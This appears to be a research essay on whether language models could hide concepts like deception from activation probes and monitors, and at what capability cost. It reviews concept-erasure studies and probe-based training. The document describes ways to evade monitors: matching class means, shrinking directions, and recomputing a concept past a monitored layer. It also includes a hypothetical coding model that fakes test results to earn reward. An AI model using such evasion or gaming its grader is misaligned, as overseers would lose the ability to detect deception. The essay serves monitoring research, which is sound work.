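Longer tasks make it harder for the model to hide information without losing accuracy. If each conversation contains ten programs, and the answers are independent within each kind of conversation, an observer could flag every conversation with at least seven yes answers. This would catch about 88% of security conversations at a false-positive rate of about 1%. To prevent this, the model would have to give wrong answers about many of the programs.

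But someone reading only the model's answers could count the yeses just as well. So the theory guarantees only that an activation monitor can detect what could already be detected from the outputs. Developers want these monitors mainly for concepts that the outputs don't reveal, such as an intention to deceive. Only experiments can show whether a model loses capability by hiding those concepts.

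## What a model loses when linear probes can no longer read a concept

Concept erasure gives a rough estimate of what a model would lose by hiding a concept from linear probes. Researchers edit the model's activations until the probes can no longer read the concept, let the model continue from the edited activations, and measure how much worse it performs. They developed the technique mostly to make classifiers fairer and to find out which concepts a model uses.

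### Guardedness and equal means

A concept is guarded against a class of detectors when no detector in that class beats a constant guess. Here the class is all linear probes. Suppose 10% of texts are deceptive. The best constant guess is to give every text a 10% probability of being deceptive, which gives an average cross-entropy of about 0.33. If no linear probe can get below 0.33, the activations linearly guard deception. This includes refitted probes as well as frozen ones, because the condition applies to every possible set of weights.

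*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that no linear probe can predict a concept with lower loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. For deception, the average activation over deceptive texts must equal the average over honest ones. The two sets of activations can differ in any other way.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex (bowl-shaped) function is at least as high as the function's value at the average. Cross-entropy is a convex function of a probe's score. If a probe gives two deceptive activations scores of 1 and 3, its losses on them are 0.31 and 0.05, an average of 0.18. If we replace both activations with their mean, the score becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. In general, replacing every activation with the mean of its class never raises a linear probe's loss. But if the class means are equal,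 this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the probe gives every text the same score, which is a constant guess. The probe's original loss was at least as high as the loss of this guess, so it didn't beat the best constant guess.

For the other half, suppose the means differ. A probe with all its weights at zero can make the best constant guess. Shifting those weights slightly in the direction from the honest mean to the deceptive mean makes deceptive texts score higher on average than honest ones, which lowers the cross-entropy. So some linear probe beats the constant guess.

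### The smallest possible edit

Many edits make the class means equal. The crudest sets every activation to zero, which destroys everything else the activations contain. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that changes the activations least. They considered every edit that multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, kept those that achieve linear guardedness, and found the one with the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited activations. They named it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. When a concept has two values, their formula reduces to

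*h*′ = *h* − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. Every activation moves along the line through the two class means, and the fraction determines how far. Because the fraction includes Σ⁻¹, it takes into account how the components vary together.

In an invented example, an activation has two components, (*a* + *n*, *n*). The concept *a* is +1 or −1, and *n* is unrelated to it, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Only the first component differs between the classes on average, so a simple method would delete that component and leave (0, *n*), an average squared change of 5. LEACE subtracts the second component from the first to get *a*, then removes only *a* from the activation. This leaves (*n*, *n*), an average squared change of 1.

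Both edits remove *a* completely and keep *n* somewhere. If a later layer reads *n* from the first component, it still works after LEACE but reads only zeros after the simple deletion. This loss is collateral damage, meaning that it comes from the erasure method rather than from the absence of the concept.

### When removal is free and when it isn't

Even a perfect edit can reduce performance, depending on the task. Suppose an activation has two independent components, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the concept is *a*. LEACE sets *a* to zero and leaves *b* unchanged, so the edit doesn't reduce the model's performance if its task is to report *b*.

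Now suppose the task is to say whether at least one of *a* and *b* is +1. With both components, the model is always right. Without *a*, it is still right whenever *b* is +1, which is half the time. When *b* is −1, the answer depends on *a*, so the model has to guess and is right half the time. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, which is no better than always answering yes. This is the smallest loss the base-rate bound allows. The correct answer is always yes when *a* is +1 and yes half the time when *a* is −1, so the error rates in those two cases must add up to at least 50%, an average of at least 25%.

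A model can hide a concept from linear probes without losing accuracy on a task, even when the two are correlated. Suppose *a* and *b* agree in 90% of cases and the task is again to report *b*. Hiding *a* from every detector would force an average error of at least 40%, because *b* is +1 in 90% of cases when *a* is +1 and in only 10% when *a* is −1. LEACE turns the activation into (0, *b* − 0.8*a*). The second component is ±0.2 when *a* and *b* agree and ±1.8 when they differ, and its sign always matches *b*. The model can therefore still report *b* perfectly, although no linear probe can predict *a* with lower cross-entropy than a constant guess.

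So a model can hide a concept from linear probes without losing any capability, even when hiding it completely would make the model much less capable. In practice, the model in this example would probably still lose some capability. In nine cases out of ten, the gap between the values for *b* = +1 and *b* = −1 has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, so a little noise in the activations would now cause errors that it wouldn't have before.

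The example also shows that guardedness doesn't guarantee low recall. The second component falls below −1 only when *a* is +1 and *b* is −1. A monitor that raises an alarm below that threshold catches 10% of the cases where *a* is +1, with no false alarms. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses such as cross-entropy but not recall at a fixed false-positive rate. A probe trained in the usual way on the edited activations would end up with zero weights and miss this signal, but an evaluator should still measure recall directly.

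### Gender in BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They ran each biography through BERT, an early language model from Google, and took one activation from the last layer to represent the whole text. A linear classifier then predicted the person's profession from this activation. After LEACE removed gender, linear probes could recover it no better than chance, and the original classifier's accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, which is 1.2 points lower than before the edit.

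Refitting also made the classifier more biased again. The typical gap between its recall for men and women in the same profession was 0.198 before the edit, 0.084 after it, and 0.158 after refitting. This is probably because LEACE equalises the average activations of men and women over all biographies, but not within each profession. Male and female nurses, for example, could still have different averages. If so, a monitor's developer could still read gender by fitting a probe to nurses alone. Similarly, in the theoretical examples, a model lost more capability by hiding when the comparison was limited to cases with the same correct answer.

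### Part of speech at every layer

In the gender experiment, only a simple classifier followed the edited layer. Inside a language model, later layers can undo an edit by rebuilding the concept from information the edit left behind. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found this in a model trained on astronomical data. LEACE removed a measure of an object's spatial extent after an early block. By the end of the next attention step, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as if it had not been removed.

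Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which removes a concept at every layer. It fits and applies an edit at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the second, fits a new edit to the activations there, and continues through the last layer. Fitting all the edits to the unedited model and applying them together may leave some of the concept readable, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

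They used this method to remove part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from several language models. They measured performance by how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of ordinary text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from every layer. They also tried an older erasure method called spectral attribute removal (SAL). The table below gives the results for Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The last column converts bits per byte into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next word, for a five-byte word.

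| Edit to LLaMA 7B | Bits per byte | Typical probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1 in 11 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 1 in 11 |
| Part of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1 in 400 |
| Part of speech removed with SAL | 3.24 | 1 in 75,000 |
| For comparison: guessing from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 1 in 23,000 |

Removing part of speech with LEACE raised loss by 1.04 bits per byte relative to the random control. That is almost half the gap between the intact model and one that predicts words only from how common they are. The other models, from 160 million to 30 billion parameters, also got much worse.

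The random control is weak because it removes little variance. LLaMA 7B's activations have 4,096 components, so removing fewer than 20 random directions takes out less than half a percent of the variance on average. The directions that encode part of speech probably carry more, and removing that much variance might do some damage to the model regardless of what it encoded. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter control in its BERT experiments, where the random edit removes as much of the activations' energy as the concept edit does.

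Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, reports a similar pattern in language models that take speech as input. These models appear to build an internal transcript of what they hear. Billa used LEACE to remove the information that predicts this transcript from all the layers he had probed, and removed 159 random directions as a control. He concluded that the models need the transcript to do their tasks.

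### Collateral damage

SAL and LEACE both achieve linear guardedness, but SAL raises the model's loss by 2.55 bits per byte, compared with 1.04 for LEACE. With SAL, the model predicts text even less accurately than guessing from word frequencies would. Since the model reaches 1.73 bits per byte after LEACE removes the linearly readable part-of-speech information, at least 1.5 of SAL's 2.55 bits must come from the method itself. Belrose and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the model's dependence on part of speech if they had used only SAL.

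SAL does damage in the same way as the simple deletion in the (*a* + *n*, *n*) example. It removes the right directions but ignores correlations between components, so unrelated information disappears from where later layers normally read it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that this makes no difference to a linear classifier refitted afterwards. LEACE and SAL remove the same directions, and a reversible linear step converts one set of edited activations into the other. A refitted classifier can absorb that step into its weights and make identical predictions, provided that the refitting doesn't penalise large weights. In the example, a classifier refitted to (0, *n*) learns to read the second component.

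The gap between 1.73 and 3.24 therefore exists only because the rest of LLaMA stayed fixed. A model that learned to hide part of speech through training could adjust its later layers, which should remove much of SAL's extra damage.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), removes far more than it needs to. It trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues applied it to 18 parts of speech at single layers of BERT. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE needed to delete only 17. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's result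 at layer 6 may therefore be due more to the hundreds of deleted dimensions than to the loss of part of speech.

Even LEACE can do harm unrelated to the concept. Its formula uses the mean activation, which Billa calculated from tokens that represent sound. When the models generated text, their activations had a different mean, and the full edit made the models collapse, so Billa had to leave the mean out of the formula. If an evaluator attributed such a collapse to hiding, the measured capability loss would be very large and meaningless.

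LEACE also isn't guaranteed to preserve what the task needs. It makes the smallest edit by distance, without accounting for how the rest of the model uses the activations, so it may change a small component that matters a great deal. Holstege and colleagues propose a variant called SPLICE, which also achieves linear guardedness but exactly preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen task. They found that it preserved main-task performance better than LEACE or SAL when the later part of the model stayed fixed.

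### Why gender was cheap and part of speech ruinous

Most of the difference probably comes from how much each task depends on the removed concept. Gender gives only a weak clue to someone's profession, and the rest of a biography usually gives much better ones. Part of speech affects nearly every prediction a language model makes. After "the old", the next word is probably a noun or another adjective, and a model that can't use part of speech has to spread its probability over verbs and prepositions too.

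The number of edited layers also matters. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, its predictions changed little for most layers, although removing the same concept did a lot of damage in LLaMA. The two models were trained on different tasks, so the number of layers may not be the only reason for the difference. But the BERT result fits the astronomy result, in which the next layer rebuilt what the edit had removed. A model that only has to hide a concept at one monitored layer may be able to compute it again in later layers, which is harder when the monitor reads many layers.

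Removing a concept from a language model's activations can also leave their other information nearly intact. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk". They used LEACE to find a single direction for it in the activations from which GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 predict the next word. When they removed this direction, the activations kept essentially all their other information about the next word (the ratios of information after removal to information before were 1.00 and 1.05). To the extent that the removal really erased verbal number, the models would lose the ability to choose the right verb form, but almost no general capability.

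The edit removed only about three quarters of the information about verbal number, according to the researchers' measure, which uses the language model's predictions instead of a separate probe. Concepts from restaurant reviews, such as whether the food was good, were harder to separate from other information. Editing the activations to remove one of these concepts left only 60% of their other information about the next word.

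Guerner and colleagues use an invented example to show why completely removing a concept can also remove information correlated with it. Suppose a language uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals its number, so removing everything that predicts number also removes the information about which verb comes next. Similarly, if a model mostly deceived people about one subject, removing every linear trace of deception would also remove some of its information about that subject.

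It is still unclear whether deception resembles gender or part of speech in these experiments. If writing each sentence requires the model to track what it is concealing and from whom, removing that information at every layer could make the model much less capable.

### The network stayed fixed

Belrose and colleagues didn't retrain any of these networks after the edits. LLaMA's later layers had learned to use part-of-speech information and suddenly had to work without it. A model that learned to hide a concept through training could develop other ways of doing its task. In the BERT experiment, refitting just one linear classifier recovered 0.8 of the 2 lost percentage points. The increase to 1.73 bits per byte is therefore better read as the effect of a sudden edit to a frozen model, and a model that had adapted would probably lose less.

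The researchers suggest building concept scrubbing into training, so that a network learns to work without linear access to a concept. They also warn that training might instead lead the network to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear form. Such a model could lose very little capability and still have the concept available, although hiding from nonlinear detectors is harder. Results from linear scrubbing therefore set no lower limit on how much capability a model loses by hiding from linear probes.

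Editing a frozen model doesn't always reduce its performance either. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, removing negation from layer 6 of BERT reduced accuracy on an inference test from 59% to 45.7%. But averaged over the deeper layers, the same removal slightly improved the score, because at some layers it also removed misleading similarities between the sentences. Testing a single layer could therefore show a large loss or none, depending on the layer.

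### Correctness and shrunken directions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied a concept much closer than part of speech to those that safety monitors look for: whether an answer given to the model is correct. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They removed a "correctness" direction from five models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, using another linear erasure method, which searches for the direction by training against a probe. Before the removal, probes told correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94. Afterwards, the AUROC was at chance in all five models, between 0.48 and 0.51.

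The theorem helps explain why removing one direction was enough. Cho and colleagues found that a simple detector, which checks whether an activation is closer to the mean for correct answers or for incorrect ones, performed about as well as a trained probe. The two classes differ mainly in their means, so an edit that equalises the means removes most of what any of these detectors use. INLP again did worse, leaving AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 rounds.

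These erasure results are detection scores, so they don't show whether removing the direction made the models answer questions less accurately. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen2-7B along the correctness direction while it wrote its answers. Its error rate varied between 52% and 61% depending on which way they pushed, while random directions had almost no effect. The model's answers therefore depend at least partly on the correctness direction, and removing it could make them less accurate.

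A single direction may also not capture correctness in general. A probe trained on TruthfulQA did worse than chance on HaluEval, another test of detecting false answers, but a probe refitted to HaluEval reached an AUROC of 0.99. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal. If a model removed only the TruthfulQA direction, a probe could probably still read correctness on HaluEval. Hiding correctness everywhere could therefore require the model to remove more directions, which could reduce its capabilities more.

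Weakening a concept's directions without removing them can leave the concept just as readable to new probes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) tested a filter that shrinks the directions along which activations vary most when a model shows a given trait, such as sycophancy or humour. New probes were fitted after the edit for seven traits in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 89.3% both before and after the filter.

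If a model shrinks a component to a tenth of its size, a refitted probe can multiply its weight by ten and get exactly the same score. A frozen probe with a fixed threshold could miss the smaller signal, so shrinking might work against a developer who never refits. It can defeat a refitted probe only if the signal becomes so small that noise or rounding obscures it, or if the probe's training discourages the large weights it would need. The model may lose little capability by shrinking the component, since later layers could also learn to multiply it by ten.

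In the same experiment, removing a single direction with LEACE reduced the refitted probes' accuracy to 66.3%, while removing a random direction left it at 89.3%. Razdan and Balamurugan didn't have the models generate text after these erasures, so this experiment doesn't measure the loss in capability either.

The theorem guarantees chance accuracy (50% here) only on the data used to calculate the class means. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted each edit on just 120 examples, which makes the estimated means imprecise, and tested the probes on questions not used to fit the edit. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) found the same limitation when it compared five ways of locating a concept in activations. LEACE performed best overall, but the directions it found for one group of speakers didn't fit new speakers well. The same problem appeared for gender and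 profession in a fine-tuned version of BERT. A model that learned to hide a concept on its training data might likewise leave the concept partly readable on new inputs, and any performance loss measured then would reflect only partial hiding.

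## What it costs to hide a concept from nonlinear detectors

The LEACE theorem covers only linear probes, so a slightly more flexible detector may still easily read a concept that meets the theorem's condition. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to explore nonlinear safety monitors. A model that had to hide from them would face a stricter condition and might lose more capability.

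### Equal means with different activations

In an invented example, activations have a single component, which is 0 for honest texts and −1 or +1, equally often, for deceptive texts. Both classes have a mean of 0, so no linear probe can predict deception with lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. Any weight that raises the score of texts at +1 lowers the score of texts at −1 by the same amount. But the component's absolute value is always 0 for honest texts and 1 for deceptive ones, so a detector that uses it makes no mistakes. A very small neural network can compute the absolute value by adding the positive part of the component to the positive part of its negative.

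Lying could produce the same pattern. Suppose one component records whether a claim is true (+1 or −1), and another records whether the model's reply affirms it. The model lies when the two disagree. If true and false claims are equally common, and the model lies equally often about both, then both components average 0 whether it lies or not. Linear probes can't detect the lies from these two components, but a detector that multiplies them can. The model loses no information by hiding its lies from linear probes this way. To hide them from every detector, it would have to drop at least some of this information at that layer, which would hurt its performance if later layers needed both facts.

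In this example the activations contain no separate signal for lying, and the detector infers it from simpler facts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) warns that a nonlinear probe may do this, so its success is weak evidence that the model itself represents the concept. The detector may still work as a monitor, but how much capability the model loses by hiding then depends on how much it relies on the simpler facts.

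### Monitors built on sparse autoencoders

An SAE-based monitor is nonlinear even if its last step is a linear probe on a few selected features. The SAE usually computes its features by taking weighted sums of the activation's components, adding constants, and applying a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative results to zero (*A is for Absorption*, 2024).

In the one-component example, an SAE might have one feature that fires when the component is above 0.5 and another that fires when it is below −0.5. Every deceptive text activates one of them and no honest text activates either, so a linear probe on both features detects all the deception that a linear probe on the activation would miss. A monitor that uses only one of the features detects half of the deceptive texts.

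*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a similar effect in artificial data, for a concept surrounded by others. The best single feature of one SAE reached an F1 score of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The SAE may also not have learned suitable features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that common SAE designs perform poorly on concepts that a linear boundary can't separate.

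The LEACE theorem still applies if we treat the features as the input. A linear probe on the features fails exactly when every feature it can use has the same mean in both classes. For a monitor with 100 fixed features, 100 means have to match. If the developer can choose again from a million features, all million have to match, which is much harder than matching the few thousand components of an activation but still easier than hiding from every possible detector.

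### What independence requires

A concept is hidden from every detector only if the activations are statistically independent of it. For deception, this means that deceptive and honest texts must produce exactly the same distribution of activations, with the same averages, spread, correlations between components and cluster shapes. If honest texts gave values on a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, while deceptive texts gave −1 or +1 equally often, the means and variances would match, but a detector could still identify the deceptive texts by checking for values of exactly −1 or +1.

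*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states independence as zero mutual information, meaning that the representation tells an observer nothing about the concept.

Earlier researchers tried to hide concepts from nonlinear detectors by extending linear erasure. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied a linear method to a large set of nonlinear functions of the activation. This blocked the nonlinear detectors they targeted, but not others. The equal-means example suggests why: matching the averages of some functions allows the averages of others to differ. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open.

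Independence also requires the model to discard information, because a detector can reverse any edit that loses none. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) tested this with an existing method that matches the means and covariances of two classes. New probes could tell toxic prompts from non-toxic ones 86.8% of the time before the edit and 71.3% after it. Reversing the edit raised the accuracy of new probes to 84.9%.

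### From an end point to a curve

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) removed a concept gradually and measured how much of the concept and the task remained along the way. Studies of erasure usually report these measurements only at the end.

Each round of their method, Obliviator, has two steps. First, a small network rewrites the activations. Its training penalises statistical dependence on the concept and rewards dependence on the original activations and, in some experiments, on the task labels. The researchers measure dependence by adding up how strongly smooth functions of the activations vary with functions of the label. If the family of functions is broad enough, the total is zero only when the activations and the label are independent. The functions must be smooth because, with limited data, a jagged enough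 function can separate any two classes by chance. Second, the method selects functions of the rewritten activations that preserve the other information without varying with the concept, and passes them to the next round.

After each round, the researchers train new classifiers for the task and for the concept, which gives one point on the trade-off curve. They stop when the concept classifier does little better than always guessing the more common value. The gradual approach seems to matter. When they tried to remove gender in one step with a single network, the accuracy of both classifiers fell at first, then levelled off before gender was fully erased.

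One of their datasets contains short biographies, where the task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has and the hidden concept is gender. The other two contain tweets, and the hidden concept is the author's race. The task in one is to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, and in the other whether it mentions another user. The race labels are proxies based on dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English.

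The researchers trained ten nonlinear classifiers to detect the concept and counted only the most accurate. Three were neural networks, and seven were support vector machines, which here classify an activation by its similarity to labelled examples. In one test, the networks did no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers compressed the same activations, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the concept had been present in the original activations and the networks had failed to learn it. An evaluator who used only neural networks in that test would have wrongly concluded that the concept was completely hidden.

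### Results on BERT

On versions of BERT fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method left the strongest detector 12 points above guessing for mentions, 13 for sentiment and 14 for biographies. On ordinary BERT, without task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator brought the detector close to guessing in every case. The earlier methods seemed to reduce task performance less partly because they hadn't fully hidden the concept.

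Simai and colleagues later ran Obliviator and a method of their own on activations from ordinary BERT. Their method also trains a network to rewrite the activations, but a second network must be able to reconstruct the original activation from the rewritten one plus the concept label. This pushes the first network to discard the concept and keep everything else. The table shows how well new classifiers predicted profession once accuracy at predicting gender had fallen to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for guessing.

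| Method | Used profession labels | Profession accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure (gender accuracy above 99%) | – | 80.5% | – |
| Obliviator | No | 56% | 24.5 points |
| Obliviator | Yes | 61% | 19.5 points |
| Method of Simai and colleagues | No | 74% | 6.5 points |

So the curve that Akbari and colleagues traced greatly overstates the loss. With the same concept, dataset and language model, a different method cut the loss by about three quarters compared with Obliviator without labels. The 6.5-point loss is also only an upper limit. Hiding gender from linear probes with LEACE led to a 1.2-point loss on biographies once the profession classifier had adapted. The experiments differ in their details, but hiding from nonlinear detectors probably does cause a larger loss here.

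The concept may not be entirely removed even at the end of these curves. On the tweets, Simai and colleagues tested for independence between race and the rewritten activations. They detected no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but with samples of 5,000 they detected it in 13 of 20 for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment. So weak a signal would be almost useless to a monitor that scores one conversation at a time, though someone with thousands of labelled cases could detect it.

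A concept hidden across all cases may still be readable among cases that share an answer, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports for linear probes. However, Obliviator narrowed the typical gap between a classifier's recall for men and for women in the same profession from 0.157 to 0.046, a much larger reduction than LEACE achieved after refitting.

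### Task labels, fine-tuning and skewed data

Obliviator lost less task accuracy when it could use the task labels. With labels, it removed race from the tweets' activations with very little loss of accuracy on sentiment or mentions. Without them, it is meant to preserve whatever the activations contain, and a weak signal, such as whether a tweet mentions someone, can disappear along with the concept. Labels made less difference to accuracy on profession at first, perhaps because the information needed to distinguish 28 professions makes up more of what the activations encode, but they helped there too in the late stages of erasure.

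Fine-tuning BERT for the task partly made up for not giving Obliviator the task labels. It made information about mentions more prominent in the activations, and Obliviator then preserved that information well without labels. For biographies, this worked only to a limited extent.

A language model that learned to hide a concept while training on its task would be closer to the case with labels, because the training would penalise any loss on the task. But the labels protect performance only on the task they describe. Akbari and colleagues didn't test what else the activations had lost, so a small loss on sentiment could accompany a large loss in general capability.

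The composition of the data mattered even more. Akbari and colleagues used activations from DeepMoji, an older network trained to predict emojis in tweets, and varied how strongly sentiment was correlated with dialect. In the 80% version, 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of sad tweets in Standard American English. They erased race without using sentiment labels.

| Share of each sentiment in its more common dialect | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | When race accuracy is 65% | When race accuracy is 55% |
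|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

The loss at the lowest race accuracy grew from 0.9 points to 14.6. The researchers attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the activations depend on each other. In the 80% sample, anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment can guess its dialect correctly 80% of the time, so removing every clue to dialect also removes much of the sentiment.

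Akbari and colleagues don't say whether the test tweets had the same skew. The test tweets probably didn't, because accuracy before erasure fell as the skew grew. If the test set had been skewed too, dialect would have been a useful clue to sentiment, and accuracy should have risen. If it wasn't skewed, the erasure damaged sentiment predictions even on tweets where sentiment and dialect had no link.

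### Whether the cost comes from the model or the data

Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects the dependencies a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". Their evidence is that they erased gender from another language model's activations for the same biographies with only a mild loss.

The base-rate bound seems to contradict this, because it depends only on the data and holds for every model. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024), seems to contradict it too, because it calls such trade-offs a property of the data and not of any learning algorithm. The paper defines two limits. The label-space trade-off depends only on how often each answer occurs with each value of the sensitive attribute, and no method can beat it. The data-space trade-off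 is the best that any method can do from the available inputs, such as photographs, which may not contain enough information to reach the first limit. Most of the more than 1,000 pre-trained image models tested in the paper fell far short of its estimates of these limits.

That last result reconciles the two positions, because a method or model that falls short of the limits loses more than the data require. A rough calculation suggests that this happened with the biographies. Before erasure, a classifier on BERT's activations assigned men and women to each profession at rates that differed by an average of 2.04 percentage points, or about 57 points in total across the 28 professions. Moving one person to another profession changes two of these rates, so if the true differences are similar, complete hiding requires the error rates for men and women to sum to at least half that total, or about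 29%. Given the sizes of the two groups, a classifier could still reach about 87% accuracy.

Ordinary BERT reached only 80.5% accuracy before erasure, so the base-rate bound doesn't force it to lose any. The losses in the BERT table must come from the content of the biographies, from BERT's activations or from the erasure method. Obliviator lost 24.5 points without labels, and at least 18 of those came from the method, since Simai and colleagues avoided losing them on the same activations.

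The claim is therefore right as a warning against reading a measured loss as a fact about the world, but too strong if it means that the data don't matter. With DeepMoji, changing only the sample increased the loss sixteenfold. Simai and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with three hidden facts, one of which they linked more and more closely to the concept. Their method kept the detector at chance throughout, but the linked fact gradually disappeared while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

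### From classifying text to writing it

The experiments on BERT represent each text with a single activation from the last layer and test whether a new classifier can extract one label from it. A model that writes text uses its activations to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so far more of their content matters. These experiments could easily miss damage that would ruin a model's writing.

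Simai and colleagues also applied their method to text generation. They trained it on the final-layer activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each activation with a version converted from toxic to non-toxic. The output became unusable. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Passing activations through the same networks without changing the toxicity did similar damage, so the cause was the error in reconstructing each activation from 512 numbers, not the removal of toxicity. For biographies, 512 numbers had been enough to preserve most of the information about profession.

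A version with 2,048 numbers, trained on more token positions, wrote usable text with a perplexity of 10.9. With Llama-2-7B, converting gender in the same way raised perplexity from 2.28 to 8.97 and reduced profession accuracy from 56.2% to 49.5%. Despite these losses, neither concept was fully hidden. New probes could still identify the original gender 63.3% of the time, down from 78.1%, and could identify toxic prompts 77.1% of the time in the 512-number version for Qwen. The topic of a prompt alone predicts its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so reducing probe accuracy below that level would mean losing information about the topic.

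The language models stayed fixed, as in the LEACE experiments, so these figures probably overstate what a model would lose if it learned to hide the concept through training. The classification experiments allowed some adaptation, because the researchers trained a new classifier after every edit, but they tested only one narrow task. Neither kind of experiment measures how well a model writes after it has adapted.

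The position of the edit also matters. Simai and colleagues edited the final layer because later layers partly undo an earlier edit, using the activations of unedited tokens. A model might keep its performance in the same way if the monitor read only one token.

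## What happens to performance when a probe's score is used in training

When developers train a language model on a probe's score, every layer can adjust, unlike in the erasure experiments. This is closer to how a model would learn to hide in practice. Developers use this training to make models more honest, less toxic or more factual. They have published more about whether the behaviour improved and whether the probe still worked than about the model's other capabilities afterwards.

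### Why developers train on a probe's score

Raters who see only a model's text may reward a convincing lie. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, suggest using a lie-detecting probe as a penalty in such cases, so that the penalty applies to how the model arrives at its answer as well as to the answer.

Probes are also cheap. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct its own false claims. They estimate that using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the corrections with web searches would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. Doing the same checks with probes cost about $3,800 in computing.

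Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, consider a developer whose many cheap raters miss lies and whose few expensive raters catch them. A probe can pick out the replies that the expensive raters should check. This helps most when lies are rare, because most randomly chosen replies would then be honest.

Training a model on a probe's score risks making the probe unreliable. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, acknowledges that a model trained in the simplest way to lower a probe's score will learn to fool the probe. It claims that fairly simple changes to the method prevent this.

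### The cheapest way to a better score

A model can respond to a penalty based on a probe's score in three ways. It can stop the penalised behaviour, continue it without the probe detecting it, or get worse at its task, for instance by giving answers that contain no lies but are too vague to help. These can happen together.

Training tends towards the response that gains the most reward for the least change to the model, because at each step the optimiser adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the reward fastest from where the model is now. Training can therefore produce an honest model even when concealment is possible, as long as honesty gains more reward for the same amount of change.

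A hypothetical coding model is given 100 tasks. It completes 60 properly and fakes the test results on the other 40, and an automatic grader gives it one point for each of the 100. The developer then adds a probe that detects every fake and deducts two points for each one, which cuts the total to 20. If the model instead attempts those 40 tasks properly, it solves 10 and earns 70 points. If it hides the fakes from the probe without losing any ability, it earns 100.

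Suppose hiding reduces the model's ability, so that some of the fakes no longer convince the grader. The model would score more by being honest only if more than 30 of the 40 fakes failed, so a moderate loss of capability wouldn't be enough to make it honest. But if it could solve 35 of the 40 tasks properly, it would score 95 points by being honest, and hiding would score less once six fakes failed. The loss of capability needed to deter hiding therefore depends on how well the model can do without the bad behaviour.

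In an experiment with real coding problems, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*) found that adding easier problems to the training set made models cheat less, with or without a monitor. This fits the reasoning above, because easier problems make an honest attempt more likely to succeed.

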